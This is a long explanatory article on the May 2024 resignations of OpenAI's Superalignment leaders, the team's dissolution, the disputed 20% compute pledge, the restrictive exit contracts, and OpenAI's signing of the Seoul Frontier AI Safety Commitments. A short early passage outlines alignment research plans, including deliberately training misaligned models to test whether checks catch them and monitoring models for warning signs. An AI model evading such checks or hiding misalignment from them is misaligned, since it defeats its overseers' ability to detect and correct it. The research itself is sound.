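# The OpenAI safety departures of May 2024 and the AI Seoul Summit

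## The Seoul commitments and the resignations that preceded them

The AI Seoul Summit was the second international meeting of governments and companies on AI safety. South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted it on 21 and 22 May 2024, six months after the first at Bletchley Park in England. On the opening day, 16 companies, including OpenAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises about severe risks from the most advanced AI. A week earlier, the two people who led OpenAI's research on controlling future, more powerful systems had resigned. One of them said publicly that the company put products ahead of safety, and OpenAI confirmed that it had disbanded their team.

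### OpenAI and the Superalignment team

OpenAI began in late 2015 as a non-profit. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work, benefits everyone. That work takes a great deal of compute, the computing power (mostly specialised chips) used to train, run and study AI models. Donations did not cover the cost, so the founders added a for-profit arm that could take outside investment, mainly from Microsoft. In May 2024 the non-profit's board still controlled the whole organisation. OpenAI completed its for-profit conversion in October 2025, as Bloomberg Government noted in *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

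On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team. Alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend, and the announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), explained why existing alignment methods would stop working. The best known, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, so it works only while people can tell a good answer from a bad one. OpenAI expected that people could not reliably do so for AI much smarter than themselves. The company wrote that such AI might arrive within the decade and could lead to human extinction.

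The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and then run it at great scale. The team would first train the system, using other AI models to help evaluate work too hard for people to grade. It would then search automatically for bad behaviour and for warning signs in the model's internal workings. Finally, it would deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether its checks caught them. OpenAI gave the team four years and promised it 20% of the compute the company had already secured. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, led the team.

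Four months later, Sutskever tried to remove OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The board, of which Sutskever was a member, voted to dismiss Altman on 17 November 2023. In May 2026, Sutskever testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had spent about a year gathering evidence for the board of a "consistent pattern of lying" by Altman, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He presented the evidence in a 52-page document.

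The dismissal collapsed within days as staff threatened to leave and investors revolted. By 20 November Sutskever said he "deeply regrets" his part, Hetzner and Ivanova reported in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* (2023). He also signed a letter with more than 700 colleagues asking for Altman's return. Leike's name does not appear in the fullest public copy of the letter that Gizmodo could find. According to CTech, Sutskever later testified that he changed sides because he believed the company would otherwise "be destroyed".

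Altman returned and Sutskever lost his board seat. In a message to staff that OpenAI published, Altman wrote that he bore Sutskever no ill will and that the two were "discussing how he can continue his work at OpenAI". Outsiders never learned the result. Hetzner (2024) wrote in *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues* that Sutskever had "barely been visible" since. So for the Superalignment team's last six months, one of its two heads was a man who had tried and failed to dismiss the chief executive and no longer had a vote on the board.

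### Eleven days in May 2024

- Monday 13 May: OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that works with text, sound and images, and made it free to all users.
- Tuesday 14 May: Sutskever announced his departure, and OpenAI (2024) named Jakub Pachocki, until then director of research, as the new chief scientist. Within hours Leike posted two words on X, formerly Twitter: "I resigned."
- Thursday 16 May: Leike worked his last day.
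- Friday 17 May: Leike explained himself in a long thread. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had dissolved the Superalignment team. Vox reported on the company's exit contracts, under which leavers who refused a non-disparagement agreement (a promise not to criticise the company) stood to lose their vested equity, the share in the company that they had already earned as pay.
- Saturday 18 May: Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published a joint reply to Leike. Altman separately apologised for the equity clause.
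- Monday 20 May: South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, and Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, wrote in a joint newspaper article that they would press companies in Seoul to show how they assess and respond to risk.
- Tuesday 21 May: The summit opened and the two governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. OpenAI published a post on its own safety practices, and Fortune (2024) reported that the Superalignment team had never received the promised compute.
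- Wednesday 22 May: The summit closed with a statement in which 27 nations agreed to work on shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government.
- Thursday 23 May: OpenAI wrote to former employees to release most of them from their non-disparagement agreements.

Leike resigned on Tuesday 14 May and gave his reasons on 17 May, though accounts differ on when he resigned. Hetzner quoted his two-word post on 15 May and dated it to the Tuesday, and Leike's thread of 17 May begins "Yesterday was my last day". *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024), published on 17 May, places the resignation "just a couple of days after" Sutskever's.

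The end of the team is harder to date. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist's Exit* (2024) put the dissolution after the two leaders' departure. But OpenAI told AFP, whose report appears with *South Korea, Britain host AI summit with safety top of agenda* (2024), that it had begun dissolving the group weeks earlier, moving its members into other projects. Axios's *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) also reported the company's "weeks ago" timing.

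It remains disputed whether OpenAI was already breaking up the Superalignment team in April, before its leaders resigned, or ended it because they had left. Both could be partly true if members moved out gradually and the team stopped existing as a separate unit the week the leaders resigned. Still, OpenAI is the only source for the earlier start. Leike called himself "superalignment lead" up to his last day, and a forum post that tracked the news as it came in, *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*, at first reported that another co-founder, John Schulman, would apparently take over Superalignment. That would be an odd thing to expect if the team was known to be winding down.

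### What those who left said, and what OpenAI answered

In a warm farewell, Sutskever called the company's trajectory "nothing short of miraculous" and wrote that he was "confident that OpenAI will build AGI that is both safe ..." He named Altman and Brockman among the leaders who would do it, and said he was leaving for a project that meant a great deal to him.

Sutskever has been consistent about his reason for leaving. He said in an October 2025 deposition that he had "a big new vision" which suited a new company better, as CTech reported in *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on OpenAI departure*. That company is Safe Superintelligence, which he founded in 2024. But he had written the 52 pages about Altman only months before his farewell, and in 2026 he told the court that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI. That testimony concerned the period before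 the board's vote, so it does not prove that he left over safety, though it does make the farewell poor evidence that he was content.

Leike wrote at much greater length. The blogger TheZvi, in *OpenAI: Exodus*, reproduced the thread in full. Leike's complaints were these:

- He had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its core priorities "for quite some time", until they reached a breaking point.
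- The company was giving too little of its attention to preparing for the next generations of models. He listed security, monitoring, preparedness, safety, robustness against attack, alignment, confidentiality and effects on society, and doubted that OpenAI was on course to get them right.
- His team had been "sailing against the wind" for months. At times it struggled for compute, and its research was getting harder to do.
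- Safety culture and procedures had for years "taken a backseat to shiny products".
- OpenAI was long overdue in taking the implications of AGI seriously, and had to become "a safety-first AGI company".

Leike had first-hand knowledge of his own team's compute. His verdict on the whole company's culture was a senior insider's judgement, and he offered no figures or incidents to support it. He did not name Altman, describe any dangerous model or mention the 20% pledge. He told the staff who stayed that he believed they could change the culture.

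Altman answered the same day, agreeing with Leike that there was "a lot more to do" and promising that OpenAI would do it. Brockman posted a longer reply, signed by both men, which said that OpenAI had raised awareness of the risks of AGI and called early for international governance. It also said that OpenAI had laid the foundations for releasing models safely, citing GPT-4 as an example, and had adopted the Preparedness Framework in December 2023 because the work would get harder. This is OpenAI's safety framework, a published document in which a company says which risks it tests for, what level is intolerable and what it will do if a model reaches that level. The two men came closest to a concession when they wrote that OpenAI did not yet know when future systems that act on a user's behalf would meet its safety bar, and that "it's ok if that pushes out release timelines".

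TheZvi found nothing new in the statement. That is a little harsh, since people can later hold a company to a publicly stated willingness to delay releases. But Leike had complained about compute and priorities, and the reply does not mention his team's compute, its dissolution or the disagreement he described.

The Decoder, citing Vox, counted at least seven people working on AGI safety who had left OpenAI since November 2023, including Sutskever and Leike. One of those who left before them, Daniel Kokotajlo, worked on AI governance and quit in April 2024. He told Vox that he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership" and its ability to handle AGI responsibly.

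William Saunders, of the Superalignment team, resigned on 15 February and answered "no comment" when people asked why. Cullen O'Keefe, who also worked on governance, left for a research post at the Institute for Law & AI and did not complain publicly. TheZvi lists an eighth departure, Ryan Lowe, who mentioned only new projects.

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, both of the Superalignment team, in April over alleged leaks of confidential information. TheZvi thought the breach looked technical and harmless from what was then known, and Sigal Samuel of Vox suspected the alleged leaks were a pretext, but neither had OpenAI's evidence.

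Five of these eight people had belonged to Superalignment, which had about 20 members half a year earlier. The team had therefore lost roughly a quarter of its members and both of its heads. Only Leike and Kokotajlo had said publicly that they left because of how OpenAI handled safety. It is hard to tell from the others' silence whether they left for the same reason, because the exit contracts gave departing employees a strong financial reason to keep quiet.

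### What OpenAI signed in Seoul

The commitments are about two pages long, and AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, has a copy titled *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They cover "frontier AI", defined as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, in France in early 2025. Eight numbered paragraphs, grouped under three outcomes, describe what the companies must do.

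The first outcome is that companies identify, assess and manage the risks of their models (paragraphs I to V). They promise to assess risks before releasing a model and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They also promise to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless safeguards reduced it. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government, and must explain how it chose them. It should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold.

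In Paragraph IV, the strongest promise in the document, companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards cannot keep the risks below the thresholds. However, each company sets its own thresholds and judges for itself whether the remaining risk falls below them.

The second outcome, accountability, has only one paragraph, VI, in which companies promise to keep the preceding commitments, including by reviewing their internal governance and assigning "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources". The text gives no figure for sufficient resources.

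The third outcome is transparency. Paragraph VII commits companies to report publicly on how they are carrying out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. They should still share the withheld detail with trusted actors, including governments, again "as appropriate". Paragraph VIII commits them to explain how, "if at all", outsiders help check their risk assessments and their adherence to the framework.

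The commitments are voluntary. The document contains no penalty for companies that break them and does not provide for outside checks. Companies may change their approach as the science develops, provided they announce the change and give reasons. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the commitments but said that other "regulatory measures" would have to accompany them.

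The duty to publish a framework required little of OpenAI, which already had its Preparedness Framework. In the same press release, Anna Makanju, its vice-president of global affairs, described the commitments as a step towards wider use of practices "like the Preparedness Framework". Paragraph VI, which promised sufficient resources for safety, was more awkward for OpenAI. The head of its alignment work had resigned a week earlier, complaining in part that his team could not always get the compute it needed.

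## What insiders and leaked contracts showed about OpenAI's promises

Leike had given no figures when he complained about compute. On 21 May 2024, Fortune's AI editor reported more detail in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), citing about six unnamed people who knew the Superalignment team's work. All of them said the team never got anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

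According to these sources, the Superalignment team drew on OpenAI's ordinary compute budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Between budget meetings, researchers could ask for "flex" compute, meaning extra chips for new projects. Senior managers routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn.

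The team still produced some research, including experiments published in December 2023 on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one. But one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's trouble getting compute began. Five said it got worse after the board's failed attempt to dismiss Altman in November 2023. Sutskever never returned to work after that, sources told Kahn, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments over chips. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the start. If that is right, the fallout from November did not cause the shortage, because OpenAI was already failing to supply the team while Sutskever, its chief scientist, led it and sat on the board.

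### What 20% could mean

OpenAI had promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Leike wrote at the time that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). The amount depended on how OpenAI counted, which the company never told the team, according to one of Kahn's sources. It might have meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% in each of the first three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

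An example with invented numbers, including the growth rate, shows how far apart these readings are. Suppose the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 gave it 100 units to use in the first year, and its total then doubled annually. The percentages are shares of the company's total compute in that year.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's total compute | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,500 |
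| 20 units every year | 20 (20%) | 20 (10%) | 20 (5%) | 20 (2.5%) | 80 (5.3%) |
| 5 units a year | 5 (5%) | 5 (2.5%) | 5 (1.25%) | 5 (0.6%) | 20 (1.3%) |
| Mostly in the fourth year | 1 (1%) | 1 (0.5%) | 1 (0.25%) | 17 (2.1%) | 20 (1.3%) |

At 5 units a year, OpenAI could keep its promise in full while the share of its compute going to this work fell from 5% to less than 1%. The promise covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so even on the most generous reading, it did not commit a fifth of the company's total compute to the work for four years.

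The team lasted about ten months after the announcement. At 20 units a year, OpenAI should have supplied about 17 units by then, but the facts Kahn reported rule that out. At 5 units a year, it should have supplied about 4. Kahn's reporting is not enough to tell whether it did, since a team receiving that amount would also have been nowhere near 20%. If OpenAI meant to deliver most of the compute in the fourth year, it owed less than 1 unit by May 2024, and nobody could show before 2027 that it had broken the promise.

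In 2026, four people who had worked on the team or closely with it told Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of The New Yorker that its actual share of the company's compute was between 1% and 2%. The blogger Zvi quotes the passage with this figure in *OpenAI #16*. A researcher on the team added that most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. The researchers believed OpenAI was keeping the better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

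If the figure is right, the team probably did not get 5 units a year either. OpenAI's total would have had to reach 250 units, two and a half times the starting amount, for 2% of it to equal 5. But some of the four may also have spoken to Kahn, so the two reports may not be independent.

Nothing in either report suggests that OpenAI planned to provide most of the compute late. Such a schedule would have been reasonable, because running the team's planned automated researcher at great scale would take far more chips than building it. But according to The New Yorker, when Leike complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If OpenAI had been saving the compute for later, she could have told him so. Leike, speaking on the record, called the promise "a pretty effective retention tool".

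It is also unclear whether OpenAI promised the compute to the team. OpenAI announced the team and the 20% in the same sentence, but it dedicated the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and wrote that it expected many teams to contribute. So a shortage in one team does not prove that the company as a whole fell short of 20%.

In a July 2024 letter published on Senator Schatz's website, a group of US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour its computing pledge. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI would keep its promise to give 20% of its computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years, NDTV (2024) reported. Kwon also wrote that the promise had always covered safety work across the company.

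The original wording partly supports Kwon. It allows for other teams, but only if they work on aligning AI much smarter than people. In the same announcement, OpenAI described its work on making current models such as ChatGPT safer as separate and additional. If the company now counts that work towards the 20%, it has made the promise easier to keep. Zvi calls the promise "massively broken". If the insiders are right, that fairly describes how OpenAI treated the team, but the promise was worded too loosely for them to prove that OpenAI broke it.

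### How OpenAI tied silence to pay

Kahn's sources asked for anonymity because they feared for their jobs, their vested equity or both. The fear about equity was reasonable. Four days earlier, Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, had described for Vox the agreement that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign. On 22 May Vox followed with a second report, based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents, and published the most important of them. They show how the system worked:

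1. Employees often received most of their expected pay as equity. Once it had vested, they tended to assume that it was theirs, like salary already in the bank.
2. When they left, OpenAI sent them a separation letter. Anyone with vested equity had to sign a release of claims within 60 days "in order to retain such Units".
3. The accompanying agreement banned them from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives. It also banned them from revealing that the agreement existed. In return they received only the equity they had already earned.
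4. In practice they could have much less than 60 days. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the exit documents expired after seven. When one person asked for two more weeks, a company representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity" and that OpenAI was "just doing things by the book".
5. One former employee refused to sign and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then dropped the threat to cancel his equity and warned that he would be unable to sell it.

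The last threat was nearly as serious as cancellation. OpenAI was a private company, so its staff could not sell their shares on a stock exchange and had to wait for a tender offer, an occasional sale arranged by the company. Someone shut out of every tender offer would still own equity, perhaps worth millions of dollars on paper, but would have no practical way to sell it.

Under the incorporation documents of the holding company that handled OpenAI's equity, departing employees lost their vested equity if they did not sign an exit agreement within 60 days. The documents also let OpenAI reduce the holdings of anyone it dismissed to zero, at its "sole and absolute discretion", and choose who took part in tender offers. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

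Daniel Kokotajlo left without signing and said publicly that this had meant giving up what would probably have become a huge sum of money. OpenAI told Piper that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Her sources close to the company understood this as a change of policy. Asked whether it was, a spokesperson told her, "This statement reflects reality."

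Kokotajlo and OpenAI may both have been telling the truth. He refused to sign believing he would lose his equity, and the company may never have carried out its threat. But OpenAI's statement is less reassuring than it sounds, because the company had no need to cancel the equity of people who signed, and most did, according to Vox.

The leaked contracts are much stronger evidence than the evidence on compute. Readers can check them, and OpenAI apologised for them without disputing that they were real. They are less useful for showing how often the company used each kind of pressure, since Vox found the seven-day deadline in two cases and the threat to block sales in one. OpenAI's quarterly allocation records would probably settle most of the argument about the compute pledge. Without them, outsiders have to rely on several people's consistent memories and a disputed percentage.

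### What Altman's signature proves

Altman apologised on 18 May, the day after Piper's first report. He wrote that vested equity was "vested equity, full stop", that the company had never clawed any back, and that the provision should never have been in its documents. He added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have."

Vox then published incorporation documents dated 10 April 2023 that contained the clauses. All three signatures on the signature page were Altman's. Kwon and Diane Yoon, the vice-president of people, had signed the separation letter. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disparagement agreement.

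Altman's signature proves that he approved the terms on OpenAI's behalf and had the chance to read them, but not that he read every clause or remembered this one a year later. Chief executives sign long documents drafted by lawyers, and often rely on those lawyers to point out anything odd. The word "this" in his apology could mean the clause itself, which he had signed, or the way staff were using it against people who left. His name was not on the separation letters that carried out the threat.

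Kwon is in a more awkward position because he signed a letter that stated the condition in one plain sentence. In a leaked message to staff, he wrote that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had caught it about a month earlier, and he took the blame for the delay. The claim that the team had only recently caught the provision is hard to reconcile with his signature, although he may have approved a template without much thought. By his own account, people at OpenAI knew about the problem in April, weeks before the public did.

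Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses had got into the incorporation documents without Altman's knowledge, and whether his signature contradicted his statement. OpenAI did not answer either question directly. The documents do not show whether Altman knew about the clause and denied it, or signed away his employees' security without noticing. The second would also be a serious failure in the head of a company that asks for public trust.

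### The release of former staff

On 22 May OpenAI told Vox that it was removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit paperwork and would release former employees from existing ones, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". The next day it wrote to former staff that it had not cancelled their vested equity and would not do so, whether or not they had signed.

In a mutual agreement, the company also promises not to criticise the person leaving. The exception has some logic, because a one-sided release would free the former employee while OpenAI stayed bound. But senior employees with good lawyers were more likely than junior researchers to have negotiated such a clause, so the exception may have kept some of the best-informed people quiet.

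The release also left the threat to block share sales unresolved. OpenAI told Vox that former employees had "historically" been able to sell at the same price wherever they now worked. That statement did not address people who had refused to sign or had criticised the company. In July, the senators asked whether OpenAI would give up its power to stop people selling, and it repeated that it would not cancel vested equity.

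Outsiders could not easily tell who was free to speak. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a forum post from soon after the release, said that OpenAI had prevented hundreds of former employees from criticising it and that few had publicly confirmed their release. A former employee who stayed silent might be content, cautious or still bound by a mutual non-disparagement agreement. In August 2024 the US senator Chuck Grassley asked OpenAI to say by the 15th whether it had removed the restrictive terms, and to provide copies of any new agreements (Grassley 2024).

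### Testimony after the release

Some former staff soon put their names to complaints that Kahn's sources had made only anonymously. In early June 2024 a group of current and former employees published an open letter on a "right to warn", campaigning for protection for people who raise concerns about the risks of AI. Members of the group accused OpenAI of using hardball tactics, including the exit agreements, to stop staff voicing concerns, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. Kokotajlo, one of the group, said the company was "recklessly racing" to build AGI first.

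Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, made the most direct accusation against Altman in April 2025. In a declaration for Musk's lawsuit, he wrote that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of the exit agreements and about his part in them. Goldman (2025) reported in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* that Markov was one of 12 former employees who asked the court to hear them. OpenAI did not comment directly on the allegation.

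Markov had interests on both sides. He worked for Anthropic, a competitor, but he told Goldman that a large part of his savings was in OpenAI equity and that he would lose a lot of money if Musk won. Futurism reports that Altman told an all-staff meeting he had not known about the clause, and that Vox then published the documents with his signature. Markov could therefore describe first-hand what Altman told employees, but he inferred what Altman actually knew from the same signature everyone else had seen. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, rejected the group's brief because its factual claims did not help her decide the legal questions.

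The case reached a jury in the spring of 2026. Rosie Campbell, one of the group of 12, had worked on preparing for AGI. She testified that OpenAI came to focus less on research and more on commercial products while she was there, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. Natasha McCauley, a member of the board that dismissed Altman, said in a recorded deposition, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us."

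Both women testified by name and under oath, so their accounts carry more weight than anonymous interviews. But as The Mendocino Voice reported it, their testimony was about the company's direction and its chief executive's candour, not the exit contracts or the compute pledge. Sworn witnesses can also misremember. In the same report, Campbell places the end of the Superalignment team in late 2024, about half a year after OpenAI had confirmed it.

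Altman also testified, and when Musk's lawyer asked whether he was completely trustworthy, he answered, "I think so", according to The Mendocino Voice. Asked whether he had misled people he worked with, he at first avoided a direct answer, then said he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the jury took less than two hours to find for OpenAI and Altman, whose lawyers had argued that Musk sued too late. Jurors could accept that argument without deciding whether Altman had told his staff the truth about their contracts. Musk said he would appeal.

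## How commentators questioned OpenAI's signature

Fortune reported that OpenAI had not given its Superalignment team the computing power it had promised on the same day that the company signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Vox had described OpenAI's exit contracts four days earlier. Few people writing about the summit that week compared OpenAI's new promise with its record on the compute promise, although the reporting was available.

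### Who connected the departures to Seoul

Several outlets reported on both the departures and the summit without connecting them. AFP and Semafor mentioned the dissolved team in their summit reports but drew no conclusion from it. Transformer, a weekly newsletter on AI policy, covered the summit, the exit agreements and the compute pledge as separate items. It also quoted the Guardian's Alex Hern, who asked what hope there was for the rest of the industry if OpenAI "can't even keep its own team together". The quoted passage is about AI companies in general and does not mention Seoul.

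Two pieces explicitly linked the departures to OpenAI's signature. In *World leaders still aren’t taking the ‘extreme risks’ of AI seriously*, published in the magazine Dazed on 22 May, Waite (2024) described the resignations, the reports of missing resources and the exit agreements, and then discussed the signature. Waite asked whether the summit's countries and companies would do as they said or keep seeking an advantage "via loopholes and a lack of transparency".

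The other piece, *Has the AI safety movement stalled?* by the consultancy SEC Newgate, pointed out that companies police themselves under a voluntary agreement and asked what would happen if they disbanded their safety teams, as OpenAI had just done. The question came up again in August 2026 with a report that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which OpenAI disputes (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

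Kahn wrote that the compute shortage called into question "whether other public commitments the company makes should be trusted", but he did not mention the Seoul commitments, an obvious example. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, didn't mention them either. His essay for the legal site Lawfare, *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (Salib, 2024), is about the company's attitude to catastrophic risk.

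Other critics doubted the commitments without citing OpenAI's record. ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development* reported that researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, wanted regulators to have the power to block unsafe models. In the Future of Life Institute's *Notes on the AI Seoul Summit*, the campaign group's policy director said "goodwill alone is not sufficient". The same newsletter covered the OpenAI resignations under a separate heading.

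The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, argued that companies could break such promises without serious consequences, and that the pressure to make a profit weakens safety practices even where intentions are good. It wanted binding law, and cited an essay in The Economist by Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had dismissed Altman. They wrote that without outside oversight, self-regulation "will end up unenforceable" (quoted in Time, 2024).

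If Toner and McCauley are right, OpenAI's record hardly matters, because a company with a perfect record would face the same pressure. An argument against OpenAI's signature in particular has to be based on what OpenAI had done.

### The argument from the earlier promise

None of these writers set that case out in full. Assembled from their pieces, Waite's above all, it goes like this:

1. OpenAI publicly promised a large amount of compute for research on controlling future AI.
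2. According to insiders, the team doing that research received only a small part of it.
3. OpenAI's exit contracts restrained the people best placed to say so.
4. OpenAI then signed new safety promises that nobody can enforce.

The conclusion is that OpenAI's signature gives little reason to expect it to act as promised.

Nobody disputes that OpenAI made the compute promise. It is less clear whether OpenAI broke it, because the wording was so loose, but the argument does not require a proven breach. Researchers on the team believed OpenAI had promised them something substantial. If the insiders are right, the company gave them very little compute and never told them how it was counting it. That is a reason to worry about any loosely worded promise from OpenAI.

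The claim about the exit contracts is overstated. OpenAI said the equity provision dated from 2019, four years before the compute pledge, so the company did not write it to hide a shortage of chips. The contracts also did not keep the shortage secret for long. They did weaken the evidence, because Kahn's sources would not give their names and outsiders could not judge their credibility. By 23 May OpenAI had begun releasing most former staff from the contracts' restrictions, so the contracts are better evidence of how it had behaved than of how it would behave later.

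The last step is right that nobody can enforce the commitments. But they differ from the compute pledge in ways that partly help OpenAI:

| | Compute pledge | Frontier AI Safety Commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | 20% of the compute secured by July 2023 | "sufficient resources" |
| Purpose | Aligning AI much smarter than people | Assessing and managing severe risks from frontier models |
| Timing | Over four years | Framework due by the summit in France; no date for resources |
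| Public evidence | None promised | A published framework and public reporting, with exceptions |

The Seoul text is vaguer about resources than OpenAI's compute pledge, which gave a number and still led to an argument about what the company owed. But "sufficient" can be tested indirectly, because the resources have to be enough for the risk assessments, thresholds and safeguards that the companies promised in the same document. If OpenAI released a model before finishing its tests, outsiders could reasonably say that it had provided too little, even without seeing a budget. The compute pledge couldn't be tested this way, because nobody knows how much research an unsolved problem will require.

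OpenAI's exit agreements make the transparency clause look worse. The clause has an exception for risky or commercially sensitive information, which Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* noted at the time, and in practice each company decides what that covers. Former employees are among the few outsiders who could tell whether a company had left out something important, but until that week OpenAI had been using their equity to keep them quiet. The commitments give no protection to staff who raise concerns. The nearest provision is a promise to guard unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against "insider threat".

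### What can be said for the signature

The commitments do not require a company to have any particular team, which answers SEC Newgate's question. A company must assign roles and responsibilities, but it can choose where to place them. Closing the Superalignment team therefore did not conflict with the commitments OpenAI was about to sign.

The team's work also differed from most of what the companies promised in Seoul. Superalignment was preparing for AI much smarter than people, while the commitments are mainly about testing the models a company is building now and holding them back if they are too dangerous. A company could neglect the long-term research and still test its products carefully. Kahn read Altman and Brockman's reply to Leike as saying roughly that OpenAI would put much more weight on testing models under development than on theoretical work about future ones.

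This is a good reply to anyone who treats the end of the team as proof that OpenAI would ignore the commitments, but a weaker one to Leike. Besides long-term research, he listed security, monitoring and preparedness as neglected, and the commitments cover those three subjects.

Supporters of the commitments also valued published frameworks because they let outsiders compare what a company does with what it said it would do. Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies, half thought this was the best commitment available short of every company adopting one specific policy. He added that people pay almost no attention to what such documents contain or whether companies follow them. He judged that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was insufficient and that OpenAI was not yet complying with it.

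Yoshua Bengio particularly welcomed the promise to halt models that present extreme risks, Computer Weekly reported, though he expected that regulation would have to follow. Tino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, said such efforts would help countries balance innovation and safety. But Tech Monitor, which quoted Cuéllar, noted that the signatories had not agreed on a common, precise definition of the thresholds. Outsiders can therefore check whether OpenAI keeps to its own thresholds, but they have no agreed standard for judging whether those thresholds are sensible.

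### OpenAI's post on the day

OpenAI did not answer these doubts directly. On 21 May OpenAI (2024) published a safety update for the summit, welcoming the commitments as "aligning with steps we have already taken" and listing ten of its safety practices. These included testing before release, monitoring for abuse, child protection, election integrity and board oversight. Semafor wrongly called them "10 fresh safety commitments", although OpenAI had introduced them as practices "we actively use and improve upon".

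The post does not mention Sutskever, Leike, the Superalignment team or the compute pledge. The closest it comes is saying that safety work "has always happened across OpenAI" and that investment in it "will only increase over time". That reads like an answer to people upset about the team, but OpenAI gave no figure for past or future investment. The item on alignment research is mostly about current models, which OpenAI said were making fewer factual errors and had become harder to trick into harmful answers.

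Some of the post is more useful. OpenAI wrote that if a new model scored above "Medium" risk under its Preparedness Framework, it would not release the model until safeguards had brought the score back down. It also said that more than 70 outside experts had helped assess GPT-4o's risks, and that its next frontier model would require better security and more time for safety testing before major launches. A reader could later hold the company to the "Medium" rule and, to some extent, to the extra testing time. But OpenAI also said that an internal advisory group only reviews the reports on a model and makes recommendations. The company's leadership, whose priorities Leike had criticized, makes the final decision, with oversight from the board.

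### Had OpenAI stopped taking safety seriously?

Salib accused OpenAI of more than breaking a promise. He argued that the company no longer took catastrophic risk seriously. If that was true, even a well-drafted new safety commitment from it would mean little.

He reached that conclusion by elimination. For someone worried about AI risk, he wrote, OpenAI was arguably the best place in the world to work. It had the most advanced systems to study, and its staff would be well placed to sound the alarm. So why would such people leave? Salib considered these explanations:

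- **The team had become obsolete.** Perhaps OpenAI had solved the problem, or had learned that its systems would never be that dangerous, and the team's two heads were desperate to stay relevant. Salib replied that Sutskever and Leike could easily have moved to equally prestigious work on making AI more capable.
- **People inside OpenAI had come to disagree reasonably about the risk.** Even then, he thought it "wildly irresponsible" to disband the team ten months after creating it, while the company's own experts were still worried.
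- **The people who left were deluded, or OpenAI had never meant its warnings.** Salib found this hard to believe, because companies do not normally advertise by telling customers that a product might kill them.

That left the explanation he favoured, that OpenAI had put profit ahead of public safety.

Salib's argument by elimination fails because it leaves out an ordinary reorganisation. Axios reported that OpenAI said it was integrating the team's work more deeply into its research teams. According to Kahn, the company told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was reassigning them. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI’s week of chaos has reopened a festering wound*, wrote that "many dozens" of employees still worked on AI safety. None of this proves that the reassigned researchers kept their old projects or got more chips, but OpenAI could close the team without ending its work.

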